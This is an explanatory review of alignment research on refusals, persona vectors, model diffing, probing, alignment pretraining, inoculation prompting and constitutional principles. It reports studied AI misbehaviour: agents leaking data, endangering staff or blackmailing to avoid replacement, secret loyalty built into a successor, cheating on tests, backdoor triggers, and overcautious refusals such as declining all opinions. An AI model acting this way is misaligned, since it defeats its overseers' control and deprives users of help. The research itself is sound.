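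OLMo-3 can evidently classify an act as wrong using information that has little effect on whether it refuses. This may not be true of chat models in general. In a less thorough comparison, Llama's refusals seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

### Refusals before post-training

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse only in post-training, when developers show them which requests to decline. They used the base versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to be chat assistants, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

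| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48% | 3% |
| Chat models | 90% | 3% |

The base models were 16 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one, even without training as assistants. Adding a refusal direction to their activity raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%. For Qwen and Gemma, a direction taken from the chat model also worked on the base model, which suggests that later training strengthened a mechanism already there.

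The obvious objection is that the pretraining data for these base models could have included ChatGPT's refusals, since Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 date from after its release in November 2022. Readers of the post added that Gemma's developers had filtered its data to reduce unsafe text, and that the data for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and examples of following instructions. If Qwen 1.5's data was similar, its "base" version had already received some of the training that the experiment was meant to exclude.

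LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones from its chat version. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. The directions also transferred less well between the two versions. A follow-up in the post's comments found a 13% refusal rate for Pythia, another model trained on older text.

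So chatbot text cannot be the whole explanation. One reader suggested that a base model predicts what an assistant would say, and that assistants in ordinary writing often decline harmful requests. The same model would presumably predict fewer refusals from a henchman. If the reader is right, the model learned about refusing from other people's descriptions and examples, with no label from its developer. The refusals that claim incompetence are weaker evidence of recognition, since a model can produce "I don't know how" without representing the request as harmful.

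Reblitz-Richardson's measurements of OLMo-3 appear to conflict with the findings for Qwen and Gemma. OLMo-3's representation of moral content had almost reached its final pretraining form long before post-training, which then rotated it by about 40 degrees. But the finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model, a weak similarity, though about twice what chance would readily produce. On this evidence, post-training created most of OLMo-3's refusal mechanism.

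Both findings could be correct. A base model can learn to refuse from its pretraining data, and post-training can either strengthen that tendency or add a more reliable mechanism alongside it. LLaMA 1 seems closer to the second case. In either case, the developer does not have to teach the model what harm is from scratch.

### From a written description to a direction

Researchers who want to find a particular trait inside a model usually begin by describing it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way of turning such a description into a direction in the model's activity. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and several other recent papers use versions of the method, which works as follows:

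1. The researcher names a trait and describes it, for example "sycophantic: agreeing with the user regardless of correctness".
2. A capable language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it.
3. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction.
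4. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, following a written rubric. The researcher discards answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended behaviour.
5. The researcher averages the model's activity over the remaining answers of each kind and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the persona vector.

To monitor a model, a developer measures how far its activity extends along this vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sycophantic answers average 3 along it and the opposite answers average 1. If ordinary answers average 1.2 before a round of training and 2.6 afterwards, the training has probably made the model more sycophantic. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) monitors seven traits this way. It describes one of them, harmlessness, as "Tendency to avoid causing harm" and expands that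 description into five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it.

The description comes first here, and it determines both the instructions and the judge's rubric. A researcher who described sycophancy as "praise nobody asked for" would collect different answers and might get a different vector.

But the model formed the pattern without needing the researcher's description. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 copies of OLMo-3 saved at different points in pretraining, and found usable vectors just 0.22% of the way through. Traits developed at different speeds, with evil appearing early and humour barely emerging by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could still steer the finished chat model. OLMo-3 had evidently begun to represent evil from ordinary text, long before post-training.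 That text included people's descriptions and condemnations of evil, so the finding does not show that a model could form the concept without them.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used written descriptions of 53 traits and separated description from judgement for one group of them. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of 17 clinician traits, such as empathy, as desirable and the other ten as undesirable. Without steering, both models they tested strongly showed the same six traits, all among the seven desirable ones.

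The method failed for "evil" in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write examples when the word appeared in its instructions. The researchers therefore had nothing to average and could not calculate a vector in the usual way. The model may have refused because it recognised what they wanted, so the refusal does not show that it had no representation of evil.

### Finding a trait before naming it

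A developer cannot describe a problem she has not thought of. Researchers have tried to get round this with model diffing, which means comparing two models and looking for any difference between them. *Diff Mining* (2026) is one such method, meant for cases where training has introduced an unwanted behaviour that appears only in rare or unanticipated contexts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They trained a network to reconstruct the internal activity of two models accurately, using only a few features at a time from a long list. Some features were shared by both models, and others were reserved for one. The researchers did not specify what the features should mean.

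One of the features reserved for gpt-oss-20b controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not known about. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. They also found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1, but earlier work had led them to expect such features.

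The copyright feature is a counterexample to the claim that researchers must describe a behaviour before they can find it. But it is only one case, and most of the features the method assigned to a single model did not reflect any meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the interesting ones, the researchers had a language model describe the features, selected those whose descriptions sounded potentially concerning, and tested them by steering. So although the network learned the feature before anyone described it, people still had to describe it before they could call it good or bad, and they needed some prior idea of what was concerning to choose which features to examine.

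*The Assistant Axis* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It began with 240 named traits, calculated a vector for each, and then looked for the main dimensions along which the vectors varied. Those dimensions had no names until the researchers interpreted them.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Much of this evidence depends on fitting a classifier, called a probe, or calculating a direction, from labelled examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the probe is trained separately from the model, so its accuracy shows that information is present in the model's activity but not that the model uses it. The paper describes a study in which researchers trained models on data where some property never varied and was therefore useless for the task. Probes could still learn to detect the property in those models.

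A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every stage of OLMo-3's training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, but the model's refusals depended mostly on other information. Steering gives better evidence than probing that a model uses information, because researchers change the model's activity and observe the effect. But a model might respond to an artificial push along a direction that it seldom relies on. Swapping activity between real requests, as Reblitz-Richardson did, stays closer to what the model normally does.

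A probe can also score well by memorising its training labels. To check for this, researchers train some probes on random labels, which can be reproduced only by memorising them. If a probe scores 95% with the real labels and 90% with random ones, the difference, called selectivity, is only 5 points, so most of its success may come from memorising. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that responds to the identity of individual words. A probe for harm could similarly respond to violent vocabulary. The harmless requests that models refused can help test for this. For example, a question about how to kill the lights in a room is harmless but contains an alarming word.

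These checks still depend on labels, and Belinkov lists the need to define a property in advance among the limitations of probing. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful requests from three existing collections and their harmless ones from two others, so their harmfulness direction depends on what the compilers of those collections had counted as harmful or harmless. The toxicity probes of Li and colleagues also relied on statements labelled by people. If the two teams of raters in the invented flattery example each fitted a probe to their own labels, both probes might be accurate, but they would still give different results on whether "masterful" was flattery when the poet had asked for an opinion.

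## Experiments that describe bad behaviour and label it bad

A warning against a behaviour has to describe it, and a model trained on the warning could learn the description without the condemnation. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) found that this happens with factual claims. Training models on documents that stated a claim and flagged it as false raised belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the flags, belief rose to 92.4%, so the flags prevented only about 4% of the increase.

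Models do better when they read the same text in a prompt instead of training on it, and some ways of wording the denial avoid the effect. Training is probably worse because it teaches a model to predict every token of a document. If a one-sentence warning that a story is false is followed by fifty sentences of the story, the model gets far more practice at predicting the story than at predicting the warning.

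Developers worry about training a model on a document that describes at length how an AI system deceived its users and then adds that this was wrong. The model might learn mainly that AI systems deceive people.

### Training on text about AI systems

A pretrained model's predictions about what an AI assistant would do depend on all the text about AI in its training data, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. This could cause self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model behaves badly because its training text led it to predict bad behaviour from AI.

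*Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version learned from ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one version's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

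The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or only appear to follow it while being secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, and wrote no documents about them.

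| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the misalignment rate, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models predict that AI will misbehave. Adding aligned examples lowered the rate much further, even on the held-out scenarios.

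The table gives weaker evidence that misaligned examples do harm, because these examples raised the rate by only six points on the scenarios they covered and had no effect on the others. A model that guessed would score 50%, and so would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers presented each pair of actions in both orders. The version trained on ordinary text favoured one position more than the other versions did, so its 45% may partly reflect confusion about the questions. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

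### Why the aligned documents describe the misaligned option

The researchers had the aligned documents written to show an AI system behaving well and to explain why it avoided the alternative. In many of them, the system considers the misaligned action before rejecting it. For instance, a document about the successor could describe how an AI system might build a secret loyalty into it, why this would be tempting, and why the system decided not to.

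This detail matters because the test scenarios present the same kind of temptation, where the misaligned action always has an obvious attraction, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. A model trained only on text about AI systems translating letters and fixing code would learn that they are helpful, but would have little basis for predicting what they do when deception would benefit them.

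The aligned documents describe the bad behaviour, give a reason against it and implicitly label it bad through the system's decision. They also worked when they were almost the only source of such descriptions. After the researchers removed other text about AI from the training data, a model trained on the aligned documents had a misalignment rate of 4% on the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose training data kept that text. Web text about misbehaving AI was therefore unnecessary, at least for this test.

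It is less clear whether the model needed the description of the misaligned option. The researchers didn't train a model on documents that showed the same good decisions without mentioning the alternative, so nobody can tell from these results how much the description or the reason contributed.

The researchers did try a different kind of positive example, by adding friendly AI characters to out-of-copyright fiction, such as a steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories reduced misalignment much less than the documents about specific choices. They suggest that too much of each story was about plot and scenery, and that good behaviour in low-stakes situations may not generalise to high-stakes ones.

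The researchers also mention another possible explanation, which is that the documents about choices closely resembled the test. The held-out scenarios only partly address this. They came from a different source, but the same AI model wrote them in the same format, and they concerned similar risks.

### Misaligned examples that seemed to help

All four versions then went through the same post-training, which included more than two million conversations followed by comparisons between better and worse replies. On the covered scenarios, with no special instructions about how to behave, the misalignment rates were:

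| Training text before post-training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% |

The model that had seen extra misaligned examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, including on the held-out scenarios, where the rates were 19% and 29%. The researchers tentatively suggest that reading about bad behaviour early in training makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as happened with toxicity in the earlier experiment with 4chan posts. If so, this supports the weaker form of the representation reading.

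But post-training didn't target this behaviour very directly. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic text and dangerous requests from users, while the scenarios tested for deception and power-seeking by the model itself. The researchers use this mismatch to explain why the model with aligned examples became slightly worse. The mismatch also makes it harder to argue that post-training found and suppressed a behaviour that the misaligned examples had made easy to find.

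The timing of the examples also fits poorly with this explanation. In other versions of the model, the researchers added misaligned documents only during midtraining or only in a short stage after it.

| When the model saw the misaligned documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 51% | 27% |
| During midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
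| In a short stage after midtraining | 74% | 46% |

The two late groups contained about a tenth as many tokens as the documents spread throughout training, yet they did far more harm. The misalignment rates they produced before post-training were well above chance, so they are much better evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than the original comparison. If describing misalignment were enough to make it easy to target, the late documents should have helped too.

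Perhaps early documents teach a model to recognise a behaviour, and later text weakens any tendency to copy it. That would fit most of the results, but it would not explain why the misalignment rate of the model that saw misaligned documents throughout fell sharply near the start of midtraining, when the share of those documents stayed the same. This drop puzzled the researchers, and it means that some of the model's improvement came before post-training could have had any effect.

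### Labels that a developer can use later

A warning inside a document is part of the text, and the model has to infer how much of the document the warning covers. Developers can instead use a special marker that always means the same thing, and control that marker when the model generates text.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version of this idea, called conditional pretraining, on models with 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer gave each sentence x of the training text a score R(x), higher for more acceptable text. The researchers put a "good" marker before each sentence whose score was at least a threshold t, and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, each after its marker. To get acceptable text, the researchers then prompted the trained model with the "good"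 marker.

The markers let a model learn from bad text without imitating it by default. The average toxicity score of the model's own writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. Removing the worst documents also worked well, but in two of the three tasks the researchers tried, it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

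The method requires a way to score behaviour before training begins, and the three tasks used quite different ones. For Python code, the researchers used a program that counts violations of a published style guide. For personal information, they used written patterns for things like email addresses and phone numbers, together with a model that recognises names. For toxicity, they used a classifier trained on comments that people had labelled. Only the style guide is a definition in the full sense that the definition reading requires, since the other two scorers depended at least partly on examples.

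Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to place the markers and to grade the results, so an insult that the toxicity classifier missed would have counted as acceptable both times.

The model also remained vulnerable to deliberate attack. The researchers had another model write prompts to provoke toxic replies and improve those prompts over ten rounds. Models trained with markers resisted better than ordinary ones, but their replies were still getting worse when the test ended.

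### Warning markers in a larger experiment

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a warning marker with several kinds of rewritten text. They first had an AI model follow written instructions to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and briefly justify each rating. Two classifiers then rated the rest of the training text, and the researchers used the higher rating to miss as little harmful text as possible.

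The researchers inserted the warning marker at random points in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of its length, and never in safe text. As the model writes, a program checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each of several possible continuations, then discards the riskier half. If four continuations had probabilities of 1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, the program would keep the two at 1% and 2% and choose between them in the usual way. The marker thus lets the developer use what the model has learned about harm to check its writing.

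Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Post-training had taught all the models to refuse such requests. The researchers then trained them further on ordinary maths problems, because even harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the maths training |
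|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rated 1 to 3 added, rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| Refusals of requests based on text rated 4 or 5 added | 25.1% |
| Articles explaining why such requests are harmful added | 20.0% |
| Warning markers added | About 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. The next three steps all brought back harmful subjects with some kind of judgement on them, and each step helped. The researchers had a model rewrite the harmful pages so that every sentence would be acceptable on its own, instead of only adding warnings as in *Negation Neglect*. A postcard of a lynching, for example, became the subject of a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

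The researchers credit the articles with teaching the model why some content is harmful. This is plausible, but each step also added more text about safety, and they did not test the same amount of text without the explanations. The table also cannot show what each step would have achieved alone.

Before the maths training, both the ordinary model and the safety-trained one refused almost every harmful request, so the extra material mainly affected how well refusals lasted. A developer who tested the models straight after post-training would have seen little reason to prefer either.

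The researchers also tried using the warning marker only in post-training. After the maths training, that model answered about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times as many as the model that had seen the marker in pretraining. But it had gone through ordinary pretraining, and if it therefore also missed the rewritten text, the refusals and the articles, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of introducing the marker early. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) studies the timing of the same methods, on the reasoning that refusals learned throughout pretraining should be harder to erode.

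### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Training examples sometimes teach something useful and something unwanted together. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A developer who wants the capitals but not the Spanish can add the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, then leave it out when people use the model. In the experiment, a model trained this way wrote in capitals much of the time but almost always answered in English.

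The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the examples are less surprising. Without the instruction, the Spanish answers are unexpected, so training makes the model more inclined to speak Spanish in general. The instruction makes those answers expected, which leaves the model little to learn from them.

Inoculation separates description from judgement more cleanly than the other methods. "You always speak in Spanish" describes a behaviour without calling it bad, and nobody has to sort the training examples into good and bad ones. The model doesn't pick up the habit of speaking Spanish, but it doesn't learn a norm against it either.

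The method also works on behaviour that developers have more reason to worry about. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by producing the answer to one visible test without solving the problem. They tried four instructions that called for cheating. With two of them, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions about something else, such as which programming language to avoid, worked much less well.

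In another experiment, Tan and colleagues used training examples that contained insecure code. Such examples can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples almost eliminated this effect, though the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed.

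### How precise the description has to be

Wichers and colleagues say that a developer must know about the unwanted behaviour in advance to write the instruction. Their results also show that she must describe the right behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to maths problems and the assistant praised and confirmed them. As a side effect, the model learned to agree with wrong answers.

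Most instructions telling the model that the user was right reduced this false agreement. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise people less but generally did not reduce false agreement. Someone who thought of sycophancy as excessive praise could therefore have inoculated the model against praise without stopping it from agreeing with mistakes. The two teams of raters in the invented flattery example faced the same problem, but this case involves a trained model.

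Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on hostile replies from an online forum. Asking it during training for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply made it less hostile afterwards. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system had no such benefit. The second instruction indicates how someone would label the reply but not what is wrong with it, and in this case the label did not work as well as the description.

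A description can work even if it is incomplete. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a user's message contained a secret sequence of characters. An instruction that mentioned unusual behaviour in response to an unusual token prevented much of this, without identifying either the sequence or the behaviour. An instruction that called the model evil but left out the trigger was much less effective, because it didn't describe how the behaviour depended on the message.

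An example can sometimes replace the description. In the cheating experiment, showing the model a sample cheat during training worked about as well as the best instructions. This counts against the definition reading, because the developer could choose the sample without being able to define cheating. Small changes in wording can also matter for no obvious reason. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

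### Whether the model must already know the behaviour

If the surprise explanation is right, an instruction can work only if it makes the model expect the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". Before this training, "You are Bob" did not inoculate the model against Spanish, but afterwards it did so about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capitals. The first result supports a version of the representation reading, in which a description is useful only if the model already connects it with the behaviour.

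Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction made an untrained model show the unwanted behaviour, the better it usually worked as an inoculation. In the four cases where they could calculate the correlation, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

But one model did not cheat before training under any of the instructions, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, and several of them still protected it. A sample cheat also protected a second model, even though it had not made that model cheat before training. A developer can use this test to choose between instructions, but an instruction that fails it may still work.

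Another difficulty is that models can refuse harmful requests, as one did when asked to write examples of evil. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out harmful behaviour often failed, perhaps because the model rejected them. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction and found that asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

Inoculation does not remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues could still bring out the unwanted traits fairly easily with other instructions. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked. A developer who expects hostile users may therefore need to add examples of refusals.

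### When a description teaches the behaviour

These experiments conflict less than they appear to. Describing a bad behaviour often makes it both more likely and easier to control. The added 4chan posts had both effects on toxicity. Inoculation similarly teaches the model to misbehave on request but not otherwise. Whether a description helps or harms depends partly on whether the developer uses that control.

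A label gives developers more control when they can use it while the model generates text. Korbak and colleagues could start generation with the "good" marker, and Maini and colleagues could discard any continuation likely to lead to a warning. A developer whose documents only end with a sentence of condemnation has no similar way to control the output. The model may recall the behaviour in a context that contains no cue for the condemnation.

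What happens in the text also seems to matter. The aligned and misaligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described similar choices, but in the aligned ones an AI system considered deceiving someone and decided not to. A model that took every sentence as true would learn that AI systems reject deception. The flagged claims were harder to learn from, since the model had to treat most of the document as false because of a warning. A developer who wants to describe a bad act may therefore be safer describing a decision against it than describing the act and then denouncing it.

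The stage of training also matters, though perhaps only for some kinds of text. Misaligned examples did most harm when they were added shortly before post-training, but aligned examples helped at any stage. Adding aligned documents only after midtraining reduced the misalignment rate to 1%. Post-training then raised it to 15%, close to the 13% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout. A developer who already has a pretrained model can get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining, but should check the result after post-training.

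Most of the models were small, and only the experiments on timing varied one of these conditions while keeping the documents much the same. Researchers could test the role of the text more directly by writing three versions of the same set of bad acts: one in which an AI system commits the act, one in which it commits the act and the writer condemns it, and one in which it considers the act and rejects it. If the condemned version produced nearly as much misbehaviour as the plain one, developers would have good reason to write about bad behaviour mainly through characters who decide against it.

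## Experiments comparing written rules, reasons and examples

An inoculation instruction deals with one behaviour that a developer already knows about. A developer who wants an assistant to behave well in general can't write one for every bad act. She might instead write one broad principle and let the model infer what it forbids, write a few rules and explain the reasons for them, or show the model good replies and hope it generalises from them. Researchers have compared these approaches since 2023. A broad principle can work surprisingly well, and explanations combined with examples have often done better than either alone, but several recent results suggest that the benefit of explanations is fragile.

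### Twenty principles or one

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares replies using written principles, so that people no longer have to label the harmful ones. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used it to ask whether the principles must name each bad behaviour. They chose five traits that an assistant might express: a desire for power, for self-preservation or for copying itself, a taste for risk, and an insistence on its own identity. They then trained a preference model as follows:

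1. A language model writes questions likely to bring out one of the traits.
2. An assistant trained only to be helpful writes two replies to each question.
3. A third model, which has had no training beyond pretraining, reads the question, the replies and a principle. The researchers record how probable it considers each reply to be the better one.
4. The preference model learns to reproduce those probabilities.

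For one version, the researchers wrote four principles for each trait, 20 in all, and picked one of the relevant trait's four at random for each comparison. For the other, they used nine wordings of a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", including a question about which reply someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

In their cleanest comparison, Kundu and colleagues kept the questions and replies the same and changed only the principles. They tested the resulting preference models on nine sets of questions, each offering a harmless answer and a risky one. For instance, an assistant might be asked whether it should shape the world's politics and economy to serve its own goals. Among models with 175 billion parameters, the general principle did only slightly worse on average than the 20 specific ones. It was weakest on self-identity, where the model favoured the harmless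 answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. A developer with a definite view about how an assistant should describe its identity would therefore do better to write that view down.

The general principle worked better on harms that neither version named. The researchers tested preference models on 500 pairs of replies where four crowd workers had agreed which was less harmful. A model trained with the general principle and a broader set of questions chose correctly more often than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained with 20 specific principles did worse than both.

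The researchers trained preference models with between 6.4 and 175 billion parameters, and the general principle worked well on the nine traits only at the largest size. Performance with the specific principles also jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The same 175-billion-parameter model supplied the labels for every preference model, so the smaller ones failed to learn from those labels, and the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller model could have interpreted the principle. The size needed for the general principle to work well has probably changed since then.

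### What the single principle left out

These results count against the idea that a developer must list every bad behaviour. But although the researchers shortened the list of principles, they still used more descriptions and examples of bad behaviour than "do what's best for humanity" suggests. Two of the nine wordings mention putting humanity above the AI's own interests, and three mention threats or risks to humanity, so they hint at the traits in the test. A model generated the broader set of 97,706 questions after seeing samples of 44 questions written for the original five traits. The labelling model also read several worked examples of the labelling task before each comparison.

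The labelling model could apply the principle because it had learned the rest of the meaning in pretraining, from a vast amount of text about what helps and harms people. This fits the representation reading and explains how a developer can manage without a definition. But the developer then gets whatever idea of human good the model picked up from that text. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem. They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, and probably to vary with language and era.

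Training assistants with the general principle had some unplanned effects. One assistant, which also learned from human judgements of helpfulness, became nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with principles about ordinary harms, and showed much less interest in power or survival. But it also stopped giving opinions on almost anything, though nobody had written a principle requiring this. When asked whether it would say that its country should welcome immigrants, it replied that an AI system should not express a view. Another assistant, trained without the helpfulness judgements, became evasive after too much training. Although a long list of rules will miss some bad behaviour, a short principle may forbid behaviour that its writer never thought about.

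### Examples that fit more than one reason

Examples also leave the developer's intention unclear, because the same examples can fit many categories. In the cheese experiment described at the beginning, a preference for cream cheese over Brie could come from a liking for affordable things, for American things, or merely for cream cheese. Nothing in the training conversations distinguished between these, and Li and colleagues tested whether written reasons could determine which one the model learned.

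As reported earlier, two copies of a model showed different values after reading documents that justified the same cheese preference differently, even though their later training conversations about cheese were identical. The conversations also had an effect, since copies that read the documents but then received only general instruction-following training, with nothing about cheese, showed the values less strongly. The model apparently learned the preference from the conversations and used the documents to interpret it as evidence of particular values.

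Without such documents, a model's tastes may reveal little about its wider values. In 2026, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* trained one model to favour coastal teams and another to favour southern ones, which an American reader might associate with opposite politics. The two models gave similar distributions of answers to political questions. Both spread their answers more widely than the original model did, so the training changed them, but not in opposite political directions. The experiment had no version with explanatory documents, so it can't show whether a written reason would have made the difference.

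### Explaining why an agent should accept replacement

Li and colleagues next tested a behaviour with higher stakes. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking company information or putting an employee in danger. These tests come from the *Agentic Misalignment* study that Spizzirri cited.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The models were trained on documents discussing this spec, then on short conversations in which an assistant followed it. None of the conversations involved using tools or reading a company's emails.

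The main rival method was deliberative alignment, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2024. A developer gives a model the spec and asks it to consider the relevant parts before answering. The developer keeps the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer follow the spec, removes the spec from the prompts, and trains a model on those examples. The trained model should then recall and apply the rules without being shown them. The full method continues with reinforcement learning, but Li and colleagues based their comparison on the first stage only.

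| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment (first stage) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. This is truer of the first model than the second, where demonstrations with reasoning brought the rate down to 14%. The documents also made it less important to train on reasoning. On both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning did better than the deliberative alignment baseline. That could be useful to a developer who reads a model's reasoning to catch bad intentions and doesn't want to train it to produce reasoning that merely looks good.

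Both methods in the table use a written spec. The experiment therefore compares ways of teaching a description, and it doesn't show how a model would do with examples that weren't based on one. It also doesn't show that explanations protect against bad behaviour the developer hasn't anticipated. The email tests were unlike the training conversations, but the spec discussed the main temptations in them, which were fear of termination and harmful means to good ends.

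### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

To separate the effect of giving reasons from that of giving more detailed rules, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated each rule and what it required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided the rules into many subrules, which made it as long as the second. The researchers trained models on equal amounts of text about each spec, then on equal amounts of demonstrations with reasoning.

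Both longer specs lowered the misalignment rate. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In a hypothetical case, an agent with a duty to protect customers might conclude that it must blackmail a manager to avoid being shut down, because nobody else could protect the customers.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
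|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |

On Qwen2.5, the reasons removed nine-tenths of the misuse and the subrules removed two-fifths. They differed by only two percentage points on Qwen3, which had less misuse to remove. Subrules specify in more detail where a rule applies, so they should help even if the model learns nothing about the rule's purpose. The further gain from reasons suggests that the purpose matters too, as it does in Fuller's example of the military truck in the park.

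Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit. They trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that shared five rules: tell the truth, refuse to help with serious harm, take tests without gaming them, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. One gave no reason for the rules. Another told the model to follow them because its constitution had assigned them. The third gave the pro-American rule as the reason for the other four.

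The models had learned these justifications. When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with a pro-American reason cited benefits to America. But neither reason consistently improved results on tests of misalignment and honesty. The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them for breaking the rule against harm. All three models gave similar arguments for why the rule didn't apply, about equally often. In response to a request about using stolen credit card details, one argued that the crime was non-lethal, and another that the user only wanted an analysis. The reasons had not prevented this kind of reinterpretation, though they had reduced it in the earlier study.

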